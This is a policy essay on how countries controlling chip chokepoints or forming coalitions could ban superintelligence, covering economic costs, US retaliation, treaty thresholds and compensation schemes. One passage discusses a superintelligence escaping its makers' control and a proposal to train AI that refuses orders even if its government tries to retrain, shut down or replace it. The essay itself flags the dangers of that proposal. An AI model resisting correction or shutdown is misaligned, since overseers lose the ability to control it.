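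Dutch ministers have fought the US MATCH Act since the spring. By late June they were in Washington for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). The government formally rejected the bill in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026), and on 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". If the bill passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Reuters (cited in Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026).

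Huxiu reported that Bank of America estimates a full ban on these sales and services would cost ASML 14% to 15% of its revenue. At the third quarter's rate of sales, that is nearly €7 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Dutch GDP. Since the Dutch government fights this hard to protect a seventh of ASML's revenue, it would be very difficult to persuade it to give up most of that revenue.

But the Dutch also object on principle. A foreign ministry spokesman told Politico that every country is responsible for its own export controls. The Netherlands could use the same argument to defend a refusal to supply American chipmakers.

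### What the suppliers would lose

The next table compares each country's sales with its economy. It uses GDP and exports for 2025 because full figures for 2026 do not exist yet. The Dutch row covers all of ASML's sales, at their third-quarter rate. FocusEconomics' *What is AI doing to East Asian trade?* quotes Goldman Sachs analysts who think that 5 to 10 cents of every dollar of American AI investment ends up in Taiwan. The low estimate for Taiwan is 5% of this year's $670 billion, or about $34 billion. The high estimate is TSMC's 2025 revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips.

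The low estimate for South Korea comes from the same analysts, who put its semiconductor revenue at about a quarter of Taiwan's. The high estimate assumes that Korean companies had 80% of a high-bandwidth memory market worth about $35 billion in 2025.

| | Sales at stake each year | Share of GDP | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: all ASML products | €47 billion | 4% | 5% |
| Taiwan: AI chips | $34–71 billion | 4–8% | 5–11% |
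| South Korea: HBM | $8–28 billion | 0.4–1.5% | 1–4% |

The Asian shares are probably higher in 2026, since Oxford Economics expected AI demand to add 10 to 15 percentage points to Asian export growth that year (*Asia Chip Export Index*, 2026). But a country would lose less income than the value of its sales, because ASML spends much of its revenue on parts from abroad and TSMC could use some of its factories to make other chips.

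South Korea stands out because refusing to supply HBM would leave the world's AI compute 53% below trend after two years, for a loss that might be as little as 0.4% of its GDP. A refusal by Taiwan would reduce compute somewhat more, at several times the cost. This comparison assumes that South Korea withholds only HBM. Its semiconductor exports as a whole came to about 9% of GDP and a quarter of all exports in 2025, and American retaliation could put many of them at risk.

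A ban could also drive a supplier country's own companies abroad. When ASML complained in 2024 about limits on hiring foreigners and on expansion, the Dutch government committed €2.5 billion to improve the company's home region and persuade it to stay. Losing the ability to export would give ASML a far stronger reason to leave. It couldn't move its factories and thousands of suppliers quickly, but it could rebuild a good part of them in the United States over ten years.

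### Taiwan and the wider economy

If Taiwan stopped all chip exports instead of only AI chip exports, much more of the world economy would suffer. Daniel Carey of Epoch AI modelled shocks of this kind in October 2026 by tracing chips through the goods that contain them. For every $1,000 that people, companies and governments in China spend on final goods and services, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States, which makes China about 2.7 times as exposed.

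US government economists estimated in 2023 that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips, which include processors, by 59%. If all chip prices rose by that much and sellers passed on the full cost, overall prices would rise by about 0.3% in the United States and 0.9% in China. These increases are small for such a large shock, but they leave out the factories that would have to close because they couldn't get a particular chip at any price. Carey's figures also describe 2022, before most of the AI boom, so American exposure is surely higher now.

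Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of GDP. That figure includes blocked shipping, sanctions and physical destruction, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a peaceful refusal to supply chips. It does give an idea of what Taiwan would risk if refusing made an invasion more likely.

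Refusing to supply chips might weaken the American reason to defend Taiwan. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty that obliges it to fight. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that American dependence on Taiwanese chips has made the island's security more important to Washington, while China wants Taiwan for political reasons and already plans to do without its chips. A Taiwanese government that cut off the chips would give up its best argument for American help and gain nothing from Beijing. That loss can't be measured as a percentage of GDP, and it makes Taiwan very unlikely to be the first to ban superintelligence.

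### How the United States could respond

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States already claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, as the legal blog Law in Action explains. The rule covers nearly every advanced chip. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC in the American sphere of influence because the company relies on machines from the United States and its allies.

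But the rule only lets the United States forbid sales, not force them. If Washington stopped sending light sources to ASML or etching machines to TSMC, American developers would get even fewer chips. A tariff on chips would be useless against a country that has stopped selling them, since there would be no imports to tax, and it would also hurt the US economy. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) finds that a 25% tariff would take 0.19% off US economic growth in its first year and 0.60% in its tenth.

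The United States would do better to choose penalties that hurt the supplier more than itself. It could put tariffs on Korean cars or Dutch medical equipment, as it threatened to do with French wine over France's digital tax. South Korea's goods exports to the United States are worth about 7% of its GDP, so a tariff that cut them by a tenth would cost it 0.7% of GDP. Retaliation was a modest risk under a purely domestic ban, but it would be close to certain after a refusal to supply AI chips. The United States has already retaliated over less, and its pressure made Canada drop a tax on technology companies within days.

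The larger threat is to security. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, borders a nuclear-armed enemy, and hosts about 28,500 American troops. The Netherlands has the most freedom of the three because it belongs to NATO and could count on some support from the EU. But cutting off Dutch supplies would take the longest to have an effect, unless the country was also willing to stop servicing machines that half the electronics industry depends on.

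The suppliers therefore avoid only the usual form of the dilemma, in which a ban that does little harm to the country passing it also stops little. If any of these three countries refused to supply chips, it would stop a great deal, but it would also suffer harm, mostly from Washington's response. A government could write its law to reduce that harm, either by acting with other suppliers or by exempting buyers who accept inspections.

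### Forethought's advice: help the United States and bargain

Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world, recommends that these countries do almost the opposite of refusing. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first, which would make the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful. Countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which it calls middle powers, would then depend on American goodwill.

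Forethought thinks they can avoid this because the United States needs them to beat China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) supports that premise, arguing that only a coalition can match the scale of China's market and factories. Middle powers should therefore keep supplying the United States and ask for guaranteed access to the best AI in return, including for their armed forces. Much of the profit from AI would also go to other countries if AI companies compete on price and most of the factories and expertise that AI makes more productive are outside the United States.

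Such a bargain needs a threat behind it. Forethought suggests that suppliers should be willing to sell chips and equipment to China if the United States denies them access, though it admits that few politicians would consider this today. It also proposes a kill switch that would let allies disable or destroy American data centres if the United States later broke the deal. As a last safeguard, middle powers should insist that developers train superintelligence to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them.

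The plan addresses the danger that one country controls superintelligence and uses it against others, but does nothing about the danger that nobody controls it. If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, a promise of equal access to it would be worthless, and the suppliers' chips would have helped to build it sooner. Selling chips to China as well would give a second country the means to try to build one.

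The last safeguard would also require developers to build a system that refused to attack other countries even if the US government tried to retrain it, switch it off or replace it. Anyone who could do that reliably could probably also prevent the loss of control that worries supporters of a ban. Forethought concedes that a fully binding version would permanently hand military and political power to AI, and would be very hard for outsiders to verify.

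The case for a Taiwanese refusal therefore depends mostly on how likely a loss of control seems. Suppose a refusal lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 19%, and Taiwan valued avoiding one at 100 years of its GDP. The refusal would then be worth one year's GDP, enough to cover more than twelve years of losses at 8% of GDP a year. Someone who put the initial chance at 0.1% would see almost nothing to gain. Even at 20%, a refusal could be a mistake if it brought on an invasion or led American developers to cut safety work to save compute.

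Forethought says middle powers could ask for a pause, especially if the United States seemed about to dominate everyone else. It expects Washington to refuse if the danger of losing control of AI looks small. But a supplier could still use the bargaining plan to ask for a limit on superintelligence first and access to AI below that limit second. A successful threat to withhold chips would also cost the supplier far less than withholding them, because sales would continue. The supplier would find it hard to make Washington believe the threat, though. South Korea's threat could be credible if it risked 1% of GDP, but perhaps not if it also risked losing the American troops stationed there.

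The threat to withhold chips will also weaken over time. As new plants open in Arizona, the United States will depend a little less on Taiwan, and continued Chinese investment will bring another source of chips closer. A supplier that wants to use its position against superintelligence has to act while developers still need many more chips than they have.

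## Wording a ban to lower its cost or raise its effect

The first country to ban superintelligence can avoid most of its losses by delaying the costly clauses until other countries join, but those clauses stop nothing in the meantime and may never take effect. The best compromise is probably to apply the low-cost clauses at once and delay the limits on precursors until enough countries have joined. Other countries could also pay the first one to act, though the best-known offer of this kind raised less than 1% of its target.

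### Waiting for a coalition

A draft agreement published in 2025 would let middle powers commit to a ban together without waiting for the United States or China. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, signing would place almost no burden on a government, but each could see how many others were willing.

Once the agreement took effect, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a non-member continued dangerous development, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree on these steps in advance and take each one together, so that no single country became the obvious target for retaliation. In extreme cases, they could treat a project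 as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The drafters hope that staying out would eventually become so damaging that even the United States or China would join.

World GDP is about $128 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, so members would need a combined GDP of $25.6 trillion and a combined population of about 1.65 billion. The table shows whether six possible coalitions would meet these thresholds.

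| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 21.0% | 22.9% | Passes |
| India and the G7 without the United States | 21.0% | 22.8% | Passes |
| EU, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 26.8% | 20.4% | Passes |
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 29.9% | 9.3% | Fails on population |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7.1% | 29.1% | Fails on GDP |
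| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 7.1% | 2.6% | Fails on both |

India matters more to the result than any other country. Without it, the EU would need at least six other countries, all among the world's most populous, to pass the population test. India hosts little frontier development, so campaigners who consider only a ban's direct effect might easily overlook it.

The four countries in the last row control most of the chokepoints in chip production outside the United States. They could do more to slow AI than any other group in the table, but they fail both tests badly. GDP and population are better measures of how well a coalition could withstand retaliation than of its power over AI. A treaty could therefore also take effect once its members controlled, for instance, all production of EUV machines and most production of high-bandwidth memory. The EU and India would have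 some of that power, because the Netherlands, an EU member, could withhold ASML's machines and servicing.

A treaty would also have to specify how to measure GDP. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), Latin America and developing Asia (excluding China) together have 22.3% of world GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, they have only 13.2%. Market rates are the better measure here because the strength of a threat to stop trading depends on how much the members buy and sell.

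### Pressure on one member at a time

The United States could respond by pressing members one at a time. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defence for policy, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. He also called access to America's defence industry "a privilege, not a right". The Strategist's *A critique of middle power strategy shows why we need it* interprets this as a hint that Washington would withdraw support from partners that misbehave.

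Access to AI is another source of pressure. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A future directive could apply only to one country's citizens and end when that country left the coalition.

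A coalition of the EU and India would be easy to break in this way. Its GDP is only about $1.3 trillion above the threshold, so if the Netherlands left, the coalition's share would fall to 19.9%. Germany, France, Italy, Spain or India could also bring it below 20% by leaving. If each of these six countries independently had a 90% chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that all six would resist would be only 53%.

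Adding Japan would raise the coalition's share of world GDP to 24.4%. India would then be the only country whose withdrawal alone could break it. The drafters could get a similar margin by requiring 25% of world GDP for the agreement to start but only 20% for it to continue.

One of the drafters accepted that the first version did not deal with this kind of pressure. The drafter said heavy penalties for leaving might help, but members would ultimately have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone, or at best to leave its country under permanent American control, would be hard to tempt away. That seems right, but few governments think this way today. Heavy penalties for leaving would also make undecided governments slower to join.

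The agreement might also come too late. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was a few years away and would bring lasting dominance, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it. The drafters concede even complete isolation might not stop those leaders by then, but hope it would slow them down enough for the coalition to prepare a military deterrent. France and India have nuclear weapons, but it is hard to imagine either attacking an American data centre, so the coalition would have to rely mostly on trade and act early.

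### Choosing the threshold

A coalition can start with only some countries if these first members can make joining worthwhile for the rest. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) calls such a group a tipping set. If its members switch together from a bad outcome to a better one, every other country gains by switching too. This can happen when each country's benefit from joining grows as others join.

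Suppose five countries, A to E, are considering a joint ban. Each member gains $2 billion a year for every other member, perhaps because members share the cost of inspections and favor each other's AI companies. Joining costs A, B and C $3 billion a year each, D $5 billion and E $7 billion. If A joins alone, it loses $3 billion a year and nobody follows, because B would pay $3 billion to gain $2 billion. If A and B join together, the others follow one at a time.

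| Members so far | Next to join | Its yearly gain | Its yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | $4bn | $3bn |
| A, B and C | D | $6bn | $5bn |
| A, B, C and D | E | $8bn | $7bn |

A and B are therefore a tipping set, though each loses $1 billion a year until C joins. They can avoid that loss by agreeing that the ban will take effect only once three countries have joined. A threshold of five would also protect them, but E could then refuse to sign unless the others paid it. If joining cost E $9 billion, E would stay out even after all the others had joined. A threshold of five would then prevent the ban from taking effect, while a threshold of three would still allow a ban among the other four.

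Heal and Kunreuther argue that climate negotiations have a tipping set, a group of countries whose joining would lead the rest to join. Hoel's model of pollution implies that they don't, because each country gains less from cutting pollution as others cut more. It is unclear which model fits superintelligence better. A country with a leading developer might even profit more from staying out of a ban as its rivals stopped. The import restrictions in the middle-power agreement are meant to change that, since a developer outside the agreement would lose customers each time another country joined.

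The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows what can happen when the threshold for taking effect is too demanding. It opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nearly 180 countries have ratified, but nine of the 44 are not among them, including the United States, China, India, North Korea and Russia, which withdrew its 2000 ratification in 2023. Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force, so nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

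The treaty has still been useful. Its members built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s. They had their own reasons to stop, including the ability to simulate tests on computers, so the treaty was only partly responsible. Members of a conditional ban on superintelligence could similarly pay for inspectors and better ways to monitor chips before the ban took effect. But unless developers halted voluntarily, they could build superintelligence while the members waited for the last signature.

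The later treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by only 50 countries, whichever they were, so it could take effect without any nuclear-armed members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change fell between these extremes. It needed 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. India could seek similar concessions from a coalition that needed its population to meet a threshold.

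Making a ban's start conditional on named countries makes sense if the ban would achieve little without them, but the list should be short. The United States and China are the obvious candidates. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Naming both would make the ban much more effective once it started, but either could prevent it from starting.

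The condition must also be clear enough that everyone can tell when others have met it. In 2009 the EU had committed to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never decided that they had met this condition, and the target stayed at 20%.

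The offer was probably too small to persuade many governments. The EU's emissions ended up about 30% below their 1990 level in 2020 anyway, partly because of the pandemic. Other governments had little reason to make expensive cuts in return for something Europe might do without them. The EU did at least act on the first 20% without waiting for them, and a law against superintelligence could also combine an unconditional commitment with an offer to go further if other countries act.

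### Cheap clauses now, costly clauses later

The table shows how a country could divide a ban into clauses that apply at once and clauses that take effect later. It follows ControlAI's distinction between superintelligence and its precursors.

| Clause | When it applies | Cost to the first country | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building superintelligence | At once | Almost none for now | Sets an example; stops little today |
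| Reporting of large chip clusters and training runs | At once | Small | Makes later limits possible to enforce |
| Ban on helping a superintelligence project abroad | At once | Some researchers may leave | Reduces leakage |
| Limits on training and automated AI research | Once enough countries join | Delayed | Stops frontier development |

A national register of chip clusters would affect few organisations if it started at 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 1,000 would have cost roughly $30 million. It could reach 10^24 computing operations, the level above which their treaty would forbid training, in about 12 days. A cluster of 100,000 could do it in under three hours, but 16 chips would need two years. The register would therefore include every site that could break the limit quickly, without burdening most universities.

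The ban on helping projects abroad could resemble the rules against assisting banned research in MIRI's proposed treaty. Members would have to make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip such research anywhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires members to apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad. MIRI's treaty would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive for other countries to recruit.

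This clause could considerably increase the direct effect of the limits on frontier development once they took effect. Suppose a country hosts 5% of the world's frontier development and 80% of that work would restart abroad after a ban. The ban would then end 1% of the world's total. If fear of prosecution stopped one in eight of the projects that would have moved, leakage would fall to 70% and the ban would end 1.5% of the total.

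The clause has weaknesses. Many researchers at a laboratory like Google DeepMind's in London are not British, and some who are could change their citizenship. A country without a ban would usually refuse to extradite them, because most extradition treaties cover only acts that are crimes in both countries. The threat of prosecution would be a stronger deterrent for researchers who hoped to come home, and stronger still once most of the countries they might want to live in had joined the ban.

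The greatest risk of a layered law is that its last clause takes effect too late. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every computer that could run it. That would cost more and require much more intrusive monitoring. A country that passes a layered law should therefore set a date for reviewing the trigger, and perhaps require fewer countries if models improve faster than expected.

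Any numerical limit also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a parliament passed a limit of 10^24 operations now and it took effect three years later, developers could by then do with 10^24 operations what takes 27 times as many today. The law could avoid this by dividing the limit by three each year or by letting a technical body change it. MIRI's treaty takes the second approach and allows emergency changes for 30 days without the approval of the member governments that run it.

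### How MIRI's treaty would build up

MIRI also puts the less burdensome steps first, but would have the United States and China take them together. Its proposed treaty would eventually forbid training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the 10^25 threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings.

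Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical path, not a recommendation:

1. The two governments jointly renounce some uses of AI, including being the first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and give notice of large training runs.
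3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.
4. The treaty takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. Governments allow it to be built with those methods.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage. Neither country seems to have promised to announce its training runs in advance, which would be a bigger step.

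Neither the United States nor China would give up its lead in the first three stages, so the plan avoids the main drawback of stopping alone. But it sets no legal limit on AI until the fourth stage. If talks broke down in the third stage, both countries would know more about each other's data centres but could keep building superintelligence. A single country with a layered law would know less about its rivals at first, but its ban would apply from the first day.

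The two designs also differ in how easily a country can leave. A country leaving MIRI's treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still act against it afterwards, with military force as a last resort. These terms would make leaving very unattractive, but they might also put governments off joining. A national parliament can't bind itself in the same way, so a British government with a majority could repeal a ban in a few days.

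### Paying the country that goes first

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. He asked other countries and donors for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. When Correa withdrew the offer in August 2013, the fund had received about $13 million, or 0.4% of the target. Drilling began in 2016.

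Every country would have benefited from the lower carbon emissions whether it paid or not, so each had a reason to let others pay. Donors also doubted that later governments in Ecuador would leave the oil in the ground. Germany, an early supporter, decided not to pay into the fund, partly because its development minister feared that other oil producers would make the same demand. In 2023, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to end the drilling without any compensation, though the state oil company was still pumping a year later. The decision to end drilling, like Britain's ban on the slave trade, came from domestic support rather than foreign money.

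Donors would be reluctant to pay for a superintelligence ban if they didn't trust the country to keep it. They could instead pay after each year in which inspectors found that the country had kept its ban on frontier development. Norway used a similar arrangement in Brazil. From 2009 to 2018 it gave about $1.2 billion to a fund for the Amazon, with the amounts depending on how far deforestation had already fallen. It suspended payments in 2019 after a new Brazilian government dissolved the committees that ran the fund.

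Paying a country like Arvia to ban superintelligence makes little sense, because it has almost nothing to lose and its ban would stop almost nothing. Paying a country that holds a chokepoint could be good value. Replacing all of ASML's annual sales would cost only about 0.2% of the combined GDP of the EU and India. Replacing South Korea's sales of high-bandwidth memory would cost the same two partners between 0.03% and 0.1%. Neither payment would replace American military protection.

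Insurance against retaliation could be cheaper still, because members would pay only if the United States retaliated. In the earlier example of a tariff on Canada, the damage would be about $42 billion, or 0.16% of the combined GDP of the EU and India. A convincing promise to share the loss might discourage the United States from imposing the tariffs. But members could easily break that promise when payment was due, especially if the United States offered to spare countries that didn't contribute. They would therefore have to put at least some of the money into a common fund beforehand.

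Payments can be made in kind. MIRI suggests giving members access to shared computing clusters for uses such as medicine, and helping poorer countries with the cost of monitoring. This would appeal most to countries with few chips of their own, such as India.

### When a conditional ban is no longer a first move

If every clause of a country's law takes effect only after other countries act, the country has promised to follow rather than moved first. The promise is stronger if the ban starts automatically once they do, because a government that changed its mind would then have to repeal the law in public. If parliament has to vote again before the ban starts, the law is little more than a statement of support.

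A purely conditional ban sets a much weaker example, because other governments can't see how it works in practice and the country hasn't given anything up. If Britain made its whole ban wait for the United States, the ban would lose much of its influence as an example. Britain could keep some of that influence by banning superintelligence at once and requiring Google DeepMind to report its large training runs.

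For a country that matters mainly as a refuge for developers, such as Canada, a conditional ban may be the better law. A Canadian ban that took effect on the same day as an American one would close the refuge just as well as an immediate ban, and it would avoid most of the expected harm from American retaliation. Canada would not be going first, but American legislators would have one less reason to fear that a ban would only send their developers across the border.
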